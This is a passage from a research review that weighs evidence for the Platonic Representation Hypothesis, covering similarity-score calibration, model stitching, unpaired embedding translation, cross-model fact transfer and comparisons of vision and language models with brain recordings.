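The levelling off shows that short captions are not the only problem. A long description may still leave out part of what is in the photograph, because the second 500 words may add little new information. Koepke and colleagues suggest testing this directly by asking a model to reconstruct an image from its description alone. If it cannot, some of the gap is due to missing information. Training may matter too, and *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) uses a theorem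 about paired views to suggest why language models match vision only partly.

The ceiling is probably too high. Two vision models receive the same pixels and two language models the same words, so some of their similarity comes from the shared input rather than from what they have learned about dogs or boats. Shared wording probably also explains why Usama and Chang's untrained language models were so similar. A vision–language pair has no such shared input, so its share of the ceiling understates how far the two models agree about the things in the picture. A fairer ceiling would come from comparing two language models that each read a different, independently written description of the same photograph, or two vision models that each receive a different photograph of the same scene.

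### Whether the models agree coarsely and disagree finely

Koepke and colleagues summarise their findings by saying that the models share coarse structure but differ in fine structure. The gallery results fit this description well, but the ImageNet results fit it less well. If the models disagreed more on finer distinctions, within-class RSA should be lower than global RSA, but it is much higher when measured against the ceiling.

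This is partly because global RSA mostly compares photographs from different classes. With 15 photographs in each of 1,000 classes, fewer than one pair in a thousand comes from the same class. Global RSA therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons such as whether a particular photograph of a poodle is closer to a particular photograph of a ferry or to one of a yacht. These comparisons depend on the details of individual photographs, such as the background or the light, rather than on fine distinctions within a category or broad distinctions between categories. When Koepke and colleagues averaged those details away, the agreement between classes was high.

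The shares also have different denominators. If vision models agree less with one another about the order within a class than about the global order, the within-class ceiling is lower, so the same vision–language score is a larger share of it. The range of 77 to 85 per cent therefore does not prove that vision and language models agree better about poodles than about the whole collection.

In a further test, Koepke and colleagues located the disagreement more directly by rebuilding each model's representations from its largest principal components, the directions along which the photographs vary most, and adding the smaller ones step by step. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with only the top three components and fell to 0.55 with all of them. For two vision models or two language models, it fell by at most 0.02.

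The smaller components are similar across models of the same kind, so they are not just noise. They contain detail that vision models and language models arrange differently. The decline across the twelve language models was only 0.05 to 0.08 with class averages, compared with 0.10 to 0.25 with individual photographs.

The same test explains the high CKA scores. CKA weights components by their variance, and the top three components account for 80 per cent of its weight in this comparison. Adding the rest lowered CKA by only 0.01. The same representations give 83 to 92 per cent for CKA but 51 to 58 per cent for global RSA because CKA puts little weight on the components on which the models disagree.

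"Coarse agreement, fine disagreement" is thus accurate if "coarse" means the few directions in which the inputs vary most, but it could misleadingly suggest that the models' representations match only at the level of categories. Some quite fine distinctions also match across modalities. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in images, and separately by how two language models represent 20 colour words. Both arrangements roughly resembled the way people perceive colours, although the researchers judged this by eye.

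More recent evidence of a close match also concerns categories. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word in a language model's vocabulary, or each class in an image classifier, the vector that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. The researchers fitted a rotation that maps one model's vectors onto the other's for some of the words, and it also worked approximately for words and classes they had left out. A rotation preserves distances, so this is a stronger kind of agreement than shared neighbours. But each model has only one vector for all dogs, so the result is compatible with the disagreement over individual photographs.

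Agreement about categories matters more for the natural abstraction hypothesis than agreement about which of two poodle photographs is closer to a third, so the ImageNet results are more favourable to it than the collapse of the neighbour score suggests. They are still limited evidence because people chose the 1,000 classes, and because two models can agree on how classes are arranged without agreeing on their boundaries.

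### How local agreement can survive calibration and still collapse

Gröger and colleagues found that agreement on neighbours survives calibration, while Koepke and colleagues found that it collapses in a large gallery. These findings are compatible because the two studies use "local" for different distances. Gröger and colleagues looked at the 10 nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs, or about the nearest 1 per cent. Koepke and colleagues also found stable agreement at that proportion (k = n/100). Agreement collapses only in much smaller neighbourhoods, which a gallery of 1,024 inputs is too small to test.

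Calibration cannot show how fine-grained the agreement between two models is. In a gallery of 15 million, the chance level is so low that calibration barely changes a score of 0.008, even though that score means the two models rarely have the same nearest neighbours.

Gröger and colleagues doubt the trend in global similarity with model size, not its level, so their findings need not conflict with the calibrated CKA scores of up to 0.82 that Koepke and colleagues report on the same Wikipedia images. The two studies also used different captions. Gröger and colleagues used the original short ones, which limit how much similarity any measure can detect.

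Koepke and colleagues suggest that the local agreement that survives calibration and the global agreement that loses its trend both reflect the same coarse overlap. The stable scores at k = n/100 make this plausible, but they do not explain why the local measure rises with model size after calibration and the global one does not. The difference may come partly from how calibration handles the best-matching layers, as Shi and colleagues argue.

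## Testing whether one model can use another's representations

A similarity score measures how similar two models' vectors are, but it doesn't account for the layers that use those vectors. An interchange test accounts for them by replacing a vector in one model with a vector from the other and checking whether the model that receives it still gives the right answer.

The two kinds of test are related, but they can disagree because a model does not use every part of a vector equally. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that the similarity of two models' kernels limits how much error connecting the models can cause. If the kernels matched perfectly, a rotation would turn one model's vectors into the other's, and the second model could use them without loss. Real kernels differ, and an interchange test shows whether the differences affect the receiving model's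 performance.

### Model stitching and relative representations

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. The input x passes through the first layers of model A (the sender), then through a simple map s, and then through the remaining layers of model B (the receiver):

output = B_late(s(A_early(x))).

The experimenter freezes both models and trains only s, the layer connecting them, which is usually linear. If the combined model is at least as accurate as the receiving model alone, the two models count as compatible. Bansal and colleagues argued in 2021 that networks with very different internal representations would fail this test.

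*Model Stitching* extended the method to networks with different designs. In small image networks, a stitch could reach high accuracy even when it connected a late layer of the sender to a much earlier layer of the receiver. Those layers should hold quite different representations, so the result was an early sign that the stitching test might be too easy to pass.

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2022, don't need a trained stitch. The experimenter chooses some inputs as anchors, a₁ to aₘ, and describes every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor:

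r(x) = (cos(f(x), f(a₁)), …, cos(f(x), f(aₘ))).

Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's vectors leaves these numbers unchanged. If two models' vectors differ only in these ways, a network trained on one model's numbers can use the other's. Researchers have used this method to connect separately trained vision and language models, but it needs some correctly paired images and texts as anchors (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025, *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*).

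### Successful stitches between unrelated models

A stitch can succeed even when the sender and receiver use entirely different information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) gave each handwritten digit its own background colour. They then stitched a network that classified by colour into one that classified by shape. The combination was more accurate than the shape network alone.

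Some information about shape might have leaked through the colour network, so the test was repeated without digits. The sender received plain patches of colour, and the receiver was a network trained on grey digits. Accuracy was 100 per cent, compared with the receiver's usual 99 per cent on digits.

They also replaced the sender with random noise, grouped around one random vector for each class, and this too was fully compatible with the digit network. With a network trained on ImageNet photographs, the noise gave 100 per cent accuracy at the later layers, compared with 76 per cent for the network on its own task. The noise failed at the earliest layers. Stitching an ImageNet network into the last layer of a birdsong classifier gave 88 per cent accuracy on ten classes of photographs, while the classifier scored 78 per cent on birdsong. They could even stitch a network to itself so that its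 representation of a 7 produced the answer "8".

Smith and colleagues suggest that these stitches work because the vectors form well-separated clusters. A linear map can send ten linearly independent cluster centres to any ten points, and the training labels determine which centre goes to which point. When they made the noise clusters less distinct, accuracy fell. They reject a shared model of reality as the explanation, since random noise contains no such model. A successful stitch therefore shows that the sender separates the test categories, but not that it uses the same features as the receiver to do so. A failed stitch is also inconclusive, because training may have failed to find a map that exists.

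Several groups have proposed stricter tests. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* suggests stitching from a network with random weights to measure how much the stitch itself learns. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) argues that a stitch can use parts of the sender's vectors that do not affect the sender's own behaviour, so it exchanges only the parts that do. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also considers which changes in the input each model ignores. Its test could distinguish models that relied on different cues, and it greatly reduced the problem of stitches that exploit information neither model had learned to use.

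How much a success proves depends on how the experimenter fits and tests the map.

| Test | What a success supports | What else could cause a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A trained stitch, tested on the same categories | The sender separates those categories | Training missed a workable map |
| A rotation fitted on known pairs, tested on new items | The new items are related to the others in similar ways in both models, and the receiver can use those relations | Too few pairs, or poorly chosen layers |
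| Translation or matching without known pairs | The relations between items are similar enough, and distinctive enough, to show which item is which | Several arrangements fit almost equally well, or the search missed the best one |

### Translating text embeddings without pairs

If an experimenter does not know which vectors correspond, no labels can force an arbitrary match like the one between noise and digits. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used this approach with text encoders, models that turn a passage into a single vector. Their system, vec2vec, learns to translate one encoder's vectors into another's by way of a shared space. It trains on two separate sets of passages and has four goals:

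- A second network, trained to detect translations, should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones. The same applies to the two encoders' vectors in the shared space.
- A vector that passes through the shared space and back to its own encoder's space should be unchanged.
- A vector translated to the other encoder's space and back should also be unchanged.
- The inner products between vectors should stay the same after translation.

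If F₁ translates from the first encoder to the second and F₂ translates back, the error for the third goal is

average of ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + average of ‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖²,

where x and y are vectors from the first and second encoders.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages per encoder, taken from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. To test it, they translated the vector for a new passage and checked whether the target encoder's nearest real vector was for the same passage. The table leaves out pairs of encoders built on the same base network, because their vectors matched at least 99 per cent of the time without translation.

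| Test | Candidates | Correct vector is nearest |
|---|---|---|
| New passages from the same collection | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| New passages, to or from CLIP's text encoder | 8,192 | 0–72% |

A program that reconstructs text from vectors could also use the translated ones. It recovered some information from up to 80 per cent of a set of company emails, as judged by a language model.

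The method is sensitive to how it is trained. For one pair of encoders, removing either the round-trip goal or the inner-product goal reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero. Cutting the first encoder's passages to 50,000 reduced accuracy to 81 per cent, and cutting them to 10,000 reduced it to 1 per cent. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

They conclude that text encoders share a universal structure which a translator can learn without paired examples. The results on ordinary text support this well, since the translator could use only the shape of the two sets of vectors. The poor results on medical records could mean that the encoders represent medicine differently or that the translator had too few medical examples. The claim covers only models with the same modality and objective, so it is narrower than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

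### Matching images to words without pairs

Schnaus and colleagues tried something similar across modalities. They averaged a vision model's vectors for each class of photograph and a language model's vectors for several phrases naming each class. Then they looked for the pairing π of photograph classes with names that made the two sets of distances as similar as possible:

minimise Σᵢⱼ (d_V(i, j) − d_L(π(i), π(j)))²,

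where d_V and d_L are the distances in the vision and language models. If cats are close to dogs and far from aeroplanes in both models, that helps to identify all three.

With ten classes there are about 3.6 million possible pairings, few enough to find the best one exactly. Most vision models did better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. The best results were 80 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 100 per cent on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes with photographs from ImageNet. Results could be unstable, as with one combination of models that averaged about 70 per cent on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 24 points across random samples of the photographs.

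The method also worked on some larger problems, mostly with fewer than 40 classes. Schnaus and colleagues chose these classes from two collections of 100 each, selecting the subsets on which the vision and language distances agreed best under the correct pairing. This shows that some large sets of concepts have matching relations in both kinds of model, but not that a typical set does. Accuracy fell as they added classes, and the search's running time grows with the fifth power of the number of classes.

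A more realistic test grouped the CIFAR-10 photographs automatically, without class labels, and then matched the groups to names. At best, 51 per cent of the photographs received the right name. Some of the match between vision and language may come from simple image statistics, such as the green backgrounds common in photographs of animals. Networks with random weights, and even raw pixels, also matched language better under the correct pairing than under a shuffled one, though less well than trained networks.

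*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* tests a text model that learns to give similar vectors to two descriptions of the same scene. On 100 ImageNet classes, without image-text pairs, the correct name was among the top five guesses 64 per cent of the time, compared with at most 56 per cent for language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The paper also proves that models trained this way on different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation. According to *플라토닉 표현 정리* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, the proof assumes idealised conditions, including a unique best solution, and uniqueness has not been proved for the training objective used in the experiments. A captioning system built on CLIP wrote most of the text behind the main results, so the text model learned from descriptions already shaped by a vision model's representations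 of the images.

### Swapping one country for another

The most direct test between language models comes from a group at Stanford. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, tested whether one model can use another's representation to recall a fact. When a language model processes "The capital of Germany is", its early and middle layers build a vector at the word "Germany", and later layers use that vector to retrieve "Berlin". Cheng and colleagues call the vector a key. Their test has four steps:

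1. Take the donor model's vector at the word "France".
2. Convert it with a rotation and a change of scale.
3. Give the recipient model "The capital of Germany is" and replace its vector at "Germany" with the converted one.
4. Count a success if the recipient answers "Paris".

The conversion is

ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A),

where z_A is the donor's vector, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average keys, R is the rotation and s is the scale. To find R, put the donor's centred keys in the columns of a table Z_A and the recipient's in Z_B. Then factorise

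Z_B Z_Aᵀ = UΣVᵀ, and set R = UVᵀ.

The Procrustes distance uses this same best-fitting rotation or reflection. The scale, s = ‖Z_B‖ ÷ ‖Z_A‖, gives the converted keys roughly the same spread as the recipient's own. All of this is calculated directly, without iterative training.

The experiment covered 12 language models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 27 billion parameters, in 20 donor–recipient pairs. The 8,800 facts came from 16 relations, such as countries and their capitals or books and their authors. For each pair, Cheng and colleagues fitted the conversion on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the layers on a second set and reported results on a third. No subject appeared in more than one set, so if France was in the test set, they had fitted the conversion without it.

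| Vector given to the recipient | Median success | Range across pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Its own vector for "France" | 55% | 44–65% |
| The donor's vector, rotated and scaled | 41% | 34–46% |
| Best control, such as a random rotation | | 0.6–2.2% |

Even the recipient's own vector succeeds only 55 per cent of the time, probably because other vectors in the recipient still carry information about Germany. The donor's vector succeeds about three quarters as often as the recipient's own. Transfer worked only slightly better between models from the same family, with a median success rate of 43 per cent, compared with 40 per cent between models from different families.

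The objection from noise and birdsong is much weaker here. Those stitches were tested on the categories used to train them, so they could succeed by learning an arbitrary pairing. A rotation preserves the distances between keys, so it can put a new subject in the right place only if that subject has similar relations to the others in both models.

More flexible conversions rarely did better than the rotation. A small neural network and an ordinary linear map with a penalty on large weights each beat it in one pair of models and did worse in 11. This suggests that the models differ mainly by a rotation, although 5,000 facts may be too few to fit a more flexible map well. Wasserstein Procrustes, which is designed to find a rotation without matched examples, did worse in 16 of the 20 pairs of models.

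Using two rotations to convert a vector from model A to B and then to C kept a median of 99 per cent of the accuracy of converting it directly from A to C. If each rotation had mostly fitted the quirks of one pair of models, the errors should have added up. A rotation that used only 256 principal components per model kept a median of 74 per cent of the full rotation's accuracy. When given donor vectors, recipients produced 18 per cent of the facts that they stored but failed to recall by themselves, so some failures of recall may come from a poor key rather than missing knowledge.

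For each pair of models, the main test used only facts that both could already recall, so the 41 per cent does not measure how much knowledge the models share. All 12 models learned from text, and overlap in that text could account for much of the match. The test can also miss differences in where models draw a concept's boundaries. One model could represent France as including its overseas territories and another as excluding them, and both could still answer "Paris".

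A vector's effect is also an imperfect guide to its meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's length. Length matters in the Stanford test too: changing the formula for the scale lowered accuracy in 13 pairs and significantly improved it in none. But one conversion gave the right answer for many subjects it had not been fitted on, which would be hard to explain if the conversion's effects were unrelated to what the vectors represent.

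Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, concludes that networks are "converging on the same neurons" and that AI companies are paying to build nearly the same system repeatedly. The experiment does not show this. A rotation mixes the entries of a vector, so two models can pass the test without sharing a single neuron, as in the rotated dog-and-leash encoding. The result supports the narrower claim that these language models arrange the subjects of familiar facts similarly enough to use one another's keys.

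### Other languages and other kinds of information

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tested models each trained on text in a single language. The researchers fitted a rotation on translated sentences and used it to move facts between an English model and models of French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. These transfers succeeded 66 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 98 per cent for transfers within one model. The study measured success differently from the Stanford group, so its percentages are not comparable with theirs. The rotation also worked for kinds of facts and positions in the text it had not been fitted on. The models had no training sentences in common, which makes copied wording a less likely explanation, though texts in different languages still describe many of the same things.

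*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* applies the test to language models, vision transformers and an image generator. It measures how strongly a vector from one model steers another towards a chosen output. Vectors mapped by a rotation had 81 to 92 per cent of the effect of those mapped by the best linear map, but in some cases both had only part of the effect of the receiving model's own vector.

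Transfer can also be weak. In a small test on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, a linear map fitted on 10,000 general texts connected a Gemma model to a Qwen model. A simple classifier trained on one model's vectors was then tested on the other's. It was right 71 per cent of the time on sports news and 64 per cent on toxic text, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and it did no better than guessing on whether reviews were positive. Between two Llama models, the best map gave 97 per cent on sports news.

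Small model size alone probably does not explain the weak result, since Cheng and colleagues got 38 per cent success transferring from a 2-billion-parameter Granite model to a Llama model. The small test used only one cross-family pair for these classifiers, with layers chosen by CKA score rather than by how well transfer worked, so a better map might exist. The tasks also differ, because a country or an author is a named thing with a definite answer, whereas toxicity and sentiment are judgements about a whole text. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to match people worst on concepts of the second kind, so success with capitals and authors is not enough reason to expect toxicity and sentiment to transfer equally well.

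## Comparing models with brain responses

Two neural networks usually have a lot in common, even when different companies built them. Both learned by gradient descent, and their training data often came from the same websites. A brain is made of living cells, was shaped by evolution, and learns over years through the senses of a moving body. If a brain and a network still represent the same things as similar, shared design is a less likely explanation than it would be for two networks. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations* therefore suggests that how closely brains and networks resemble each other may be evidence for or against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

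Comparing language models with brain responses is a weaker way to rule out shared data as the cause of their similarity, because a language model could resemble a brain by learning from what people wrote.

### Encoding models, noise ceilings and the choice of layer

In a typical experiment, a person or a monkey views photographs while an instrument records the brain's response to each one. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) use sensors outside the skull to detect the brain's electrical and magnetic signals, respectively. Both track brain activity much faster than fMRI but locate it less precisely. Electrodes in a monkey's brain record the firing of neurons directly.

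Researchers can compare these recordings with a model using CKA or RSA, just as they would compare two models. Another common method is an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain responses from a model's representations. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, use the form

ŷ = Wz + b,

where z is the model's vector for an image and ŷ is the predicted response of each voxel, neuron or sensor. They choose W and b to minimise

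Σ‖y − ŷ‖² + α‖W‖²,

where y is the recorded response and α sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a model with more vector entries than there are images could usually reproduce the recorded responses exactly, noise included. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses to images that the regression did not use.

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the brain responds slightly differently each time it receives the same image. The noise ceiling is the best score that this variability allows. Suppose the images cause variance S in a voxel's response and noise adds variance N. If the experimenter averages the responses to n showings of each image, a perfect model would reach a correlation of

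√(S ÷ (S + N/n)).

With three times as much noise as signal, the ceiling is 0.5 for one showing and 0.89 for twelve. Researchers divide a model's correlation by the ceiling, so a raw correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.8 with one showing and 0.45 with twelve. When recordings are noisy, the final score therefore depends heavily on the estimate of the ceiling.

The experimenter must also choose which of the model's layers to use. Trying every layer on the test images and reporting the best would inflate the score, as does searching for the best pair of layers when comparing two models. Gokce and colleagues choose the layer using only the training images. For each layer, they repeatedly fit the regression on four fifths of those images and score it on the rest. They keep the layer with the highest average score across subjects. In language models, the best layer is often in the middle. Lopez-Cardona,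 Idesis and colleagues (2026) examine this pattern alongside the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in *Brain–Language Model Alignment*, a review of 25 fMRI studies.

An encoding model predicts brain responses from a model's features, but not the reverse. The regression can stretch some directions in the model's feature space and ignore others. A high score therefore shows that a linear map can extract the information in the brain recording from the model, but not that the model and the brain have the same geometry. The score also does not fall when the model represents things that the brain does not.

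### Brain similarity and performance in 630 models

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that better models are more like brains. The study compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI recordings of four people who viewed thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. The vision models received the same photographs, while the language models received a caption of each photograph in a prompt that asked them to consider the image described.

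Shen and colleagues measured similarity with the version of CKA that gives more weight to close pairs. They divided the cortex into 180 regions. For each model, they took the representations about three quarters of the way through the network and averaged the scores of the nine best-matching regions (the top 5 per cent).

This score had a correlation of 0.89 with the language models' performance on reasoning, knowledge and language tests, and of 0.53 with the vision models' accuracy on ImageNet. Performance thus accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation in brain similarity among the language models and 28 per cent among the vision models. In both groups, a logarithmic curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, so similarity rose more slowly at higher performance.

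The people saw pictures and the language models read captions, so the match between them cannot come from pixels or wording. The language models nevertheless had higher similarity scores overall than the vision models. The language models matched best in limbic and other integrative regions, and the vision models in visual ones. The nine best regions can differ from model to model, so the correlations of 0.89 and 0.53 may describe different parts of the brain.

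CKA also tends to rise with a model's width, and stronger language models are usually wider. Murphy and colleagues showed that calibrating scores against shuffled recordings matters with brain data, but Shen and colleagues did not do this. They did find that nearest-neighbour measures, which width does not inflate, ranked the models in much the same order. Width is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, although it could have strengthened the correlation.

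The 36 language models also amount to fewer than 36 independent cases, because many belong to a few families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and some are retrained versions of others in the sample. The results for the four people correlate at 0.97 or higher. This rules out a quirk of one person's brain as the explanation, but a flaw in the measure would affect all four people's results in the same way.

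Shen and colleagues also tracked the brain similarity of some models during training. In the MixNet vision models, brain similarity reached about 85 per cent of its maximum after a fifth of the training, while accuracy rose more gradually. In the Pythia language models, brain similarity levelled off after about a tenth of the training, when scores on two language tests had reached only about half their maximum. The researchers suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards high performance.

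The order of events does not establish that. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks learn simple features early and represent them strongly, so early similarity to the brain may reflect simple features that many systems share. The Pythia result counts somewhat against the convergence argument, because much of the later improvement in skill came without any overall gain in similarity to the brain.

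### The plateau in vision models

A logarithmic curve keeps rising, however slowly. Gokce and colleagues tested whether brain similarity instead approaches a limit. They used a collection of more than 600 vision models that differ systematically in size, training data and architecture, and eight sets of recordings: three from electrodes in monkeys, and two fMRI, two EEG and one MEG set from people. To the scores from their encoding models they fitted the curve

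S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^−α,

where S is the score after correction for noise and X is the number of training images, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. As X grows, the subtracted term shrinks towards zero and the score approaches E. If α were 0.5 and a large model were 0.2 below the limit, a hundred times as much training data would bring it to within about 0.02. Another hundredfold increase would add less than that.

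Scores rose with scale and then levelled off in all eight datasets. Adding training images raised scores more than adding parameters did. Gokce and colleagues left a second group of models out of the fit, including larger ones with other training objectives, such as CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. These followed the same curves, so the plateau extends beyond the models used in the fit.

Architecture made a large difference only when training data were scarce. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system, scored well after very little training, while vision transformers scored lower. With more data the gap narrowed, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. Gokce and colleagues suggest that increasing scale leads models towards a common kind of representation.

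Equal scores for predicting brain responses are weak evidence that two models share a representation. Suppose half of the predictable variation in a group of neurons' responses depends on the kind of object in the picture and the other half on its texture. A model that represents only the kind of object and one that represents only texture would get the same score, although they have nothing in common. To show that models share a representation, researchers would have to compare them with each other as well as with the brain.

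The height of the plateau also depends on the amount of brain data. The regression learns its weights from a limited number of images, and its predictions improved steadily as Gokce and colleagues added more. They fitted a curve to this improvement too.

| Recording | Average noise ceiling | Score with all available data | Limit of the fitted curve as brain data grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys, electrodes | 0.98 | 0.80 | above 0.9 |
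| People, fMRI, everyday scenes | 0.55 | 0.69 | about 0.8 |
| People, fMRI, objects | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| People, EEG, 80 showings of each test image | 0.49 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| People, MEG | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| People, EEG, 12 showings | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

A limit of exactly 1, the highest possible score, probably means that these data do not yet show levelling off. It does not establish that current models could predict the responses perfectly. Part of the shortfall in a score of 0.46 comes from the regression, so the score does not mean that the model lacks the rest of what the brain represents. The plateau shows that more training on ordinary images has stopped helping under these conditions.

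Training on brain recordings can take models slightly past the plateau. When Gokce and colleagues trained a small vision transformer to predict brain responses as well as classify photographs, its average score for matching brain responses rose from 0.529 to 0.535, but its classification accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. Four other networks showed the same trade-off. If better performance alone made models more brain-like, training them to be more brain-like should not reduce their performance. The effect is small, though, and noise in the recordings may account for some of the lost accuracy.

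Raugel and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, report more favourable results for scale. They trained versions of DINOv3 that differed in size, amount of training and type of image, and compared them with fMRI and MEG recordings. All three factors affected similarity to the brain, and the largest models trained on the most images of the kind people usually see came closest. The models matched early sensory areas first and needed much more training to match prefrontal ones. The importance of training data fits with Gokce and colleagues' results, but it also means that the resemblance depends partly on the choice of images.

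### When more accurate models match neurons less well

For some neurons, the trend may reverse. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Linsley, Feng and Serre that compared vision models with neurons in high-level visual areas. Among models with an ImageNet accuracy above about 70 per cent, the more accurate ones explained less of the variation in the neurons' responses and matched human judgements less well. Mineault recalls that a fellow neuroscientist, Jim DiCarlo, had noticed signs of this decline by about 2018.

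Gokce and colleagues found no such reversal. In their data, more accurate models had higher average scores, though scores differed little among the best models. But the average includes early visual areas and several kinds of human recording, so a decline in the match with high-level neurons might not show up in it. The evidence on behaviour conflicts more directly. According to Mineault, an earlier study by Gokce and Schrimpf found that, with more data, the match with human behaviour kept improving after the match with neurons had levelled off.

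Mineault adds that networks explain only about half of the variance in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a high-level visual area, and that this share has changed little in ten years. He concludes that vision models and brains "are not on a path to convergence". This is a reasonable description of models trained on images in the usual ways, but it may not apply to models trained on other kinds of data. It also depends on how much of the unexplained variance would remain with more recordings and better regressions.

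A decline in brain similarity among the most accurate models would be a problem for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. One possible reply is that ImageNet accuracy stops being a good measure of visual competence once models score highly on it. A model can gain the last few percentage points by learning fine details that separate dog breeds, or backgrounds that happen to go with certain labels, neither of which is much use to a monkey. On this account, the most accurate models are specialised for a human labelling task. The reply would be more convincing if researchers showed that brain similarity still rose with some broader measure of visual skill.

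### Predicting models from brains

An encoding model predicts brain responses from a network's units, so it cannot detect features that the network represents but the brain does not. Muzellec and Kar (2026) looked for such features by reversing the regression to predict the network's units from recorded neurons. Mineault reports that this reverse prediction is harder than the usual kind. Muzellec and Kar conclude that some units reflect "biologically inaccessible dimensions", meaning features that the brain activity does not contain.

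The conclusion needs some caution because electrodes record only a small sample of the neurons in an area, so a feature absent from the recording may be present in neurons nearby. Neural responses are also noisy, while a network's outputs are not, which makes neurons worse predictors even when both systems contain the same information. However, incomplete recording is less likely to be the whole explanation, because networks trained on images altered slightly to cause mistakes (adversarial training) were easier to predict from neurons. This suggests that some of the extra features are fragile cues that help with ordinary photographs but fail after small changes. Mineault favours this interpretation.

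Results from reverse prediction seem to conflict with Chen and Bonner (2025), who found a small number of universal dimensions shared by brains and by networks that differ in architecture and random starting weights. Mineault attributes the apparent conflict to their method, which combines principal components with RSA and so is barely sensitive to the many network dimensions that each carry little variance.

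Suppose a brain area has ten independent dimensions, each with a variance of 10. A network has the same ten dimensions and another 200 of its own, each with a variance of 0.1. The comparisons come out as follows:

- The network predicts the brain perfectly, since it contains all ten of the brain's dimensions.
- The brain predicts only 10 of the network's 210 dimensions.
- Linear CKA is 1,000 ÷ √(1,002 × 1,000), or 0.999.

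A researcher who used CKA or an encoding model would conclude that the two systems are almost the same, while one who used reverse prediction would conclude that most of the network has no counterpart in the brain. Both findings are correct, because the network shares a small set of dimensions with the brain and also has many of its own.

The variance in real neural responses is spread unevenly enough across components for this to matter. Stringer and colleagues (2019) found that the variance of the nth principal component in a mouse's first visual area falls roughly as 1/n. If two systems each had 1,000 components that followed this rule, the first ten would account for 39 per cent of the variance but 94 per cent of the weight in CKA. The score would therefore depend mostly on how well the systems agreed on those ten.

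The shared core is still evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, especially if it contains categories such as "dog". The 162 vision models shared many such categories, but they also relied on their less common dimensions, so low agreement on those dimensions cannot be dismissed as noise. The concepts that Yudkowsky expects to be alien could be among them. Testing this would require finding out what the less common dimensions represent and whether the network uses them to decide what to do.

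### Whether prediction can explain the brain

In November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Mineault and fellow neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they discussed whether AI models that predict brain activity will help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body. The article describes large investments in models trained directly on brain recordings, with Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink among the organisations involved. Such models are poor evidence for convergence because their developers train them to match the brain.

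Mineault argues that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes convergence the default expectation, so neuroscientists should focus on where capable networks and brains diverge. If the hypothesis were exactly true, they could wait for AI models to improve until the models matched the brain. He thinks the remaining differences may reveal constraints particular to the brain, and perhaps the source of its robustness.

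Critics of brain scores doubt that a good prediction reveals much about the brain. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, argues that a score rarely shows why a model resembles the brain. For example, models trained only on text can predict responses in the auditory cortex, perhaps because the regression uses something correlated with sound, such as word length. Similarly, dogs in pictures often appear on grass, so a model that represents grass could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to dogs.

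Gokce and colleagues' use of linear regression partly answers this criticism. A simple map is less able to create a match from unrelated information, and they test it on new images. In one of their EEG datasets, the test images show kinds of object absent from the training images. Random noise, which passed the stitching tests of Smith and colleagues, would fail here because it carries no information about a new image. However, linear regression cannot remove a correlation that exists in both the training and test images, and Gokce and colleagues accept that better prediction alone does not show that a model and a brain work in the same way.

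Toneva proposes that researchers treat AI models as model organisms, which they can alter to find out why the models resemble the brain. If a language model still predicted responses in auditory cortex after researchers removed its information about word length, that information would not explain the resemblance.

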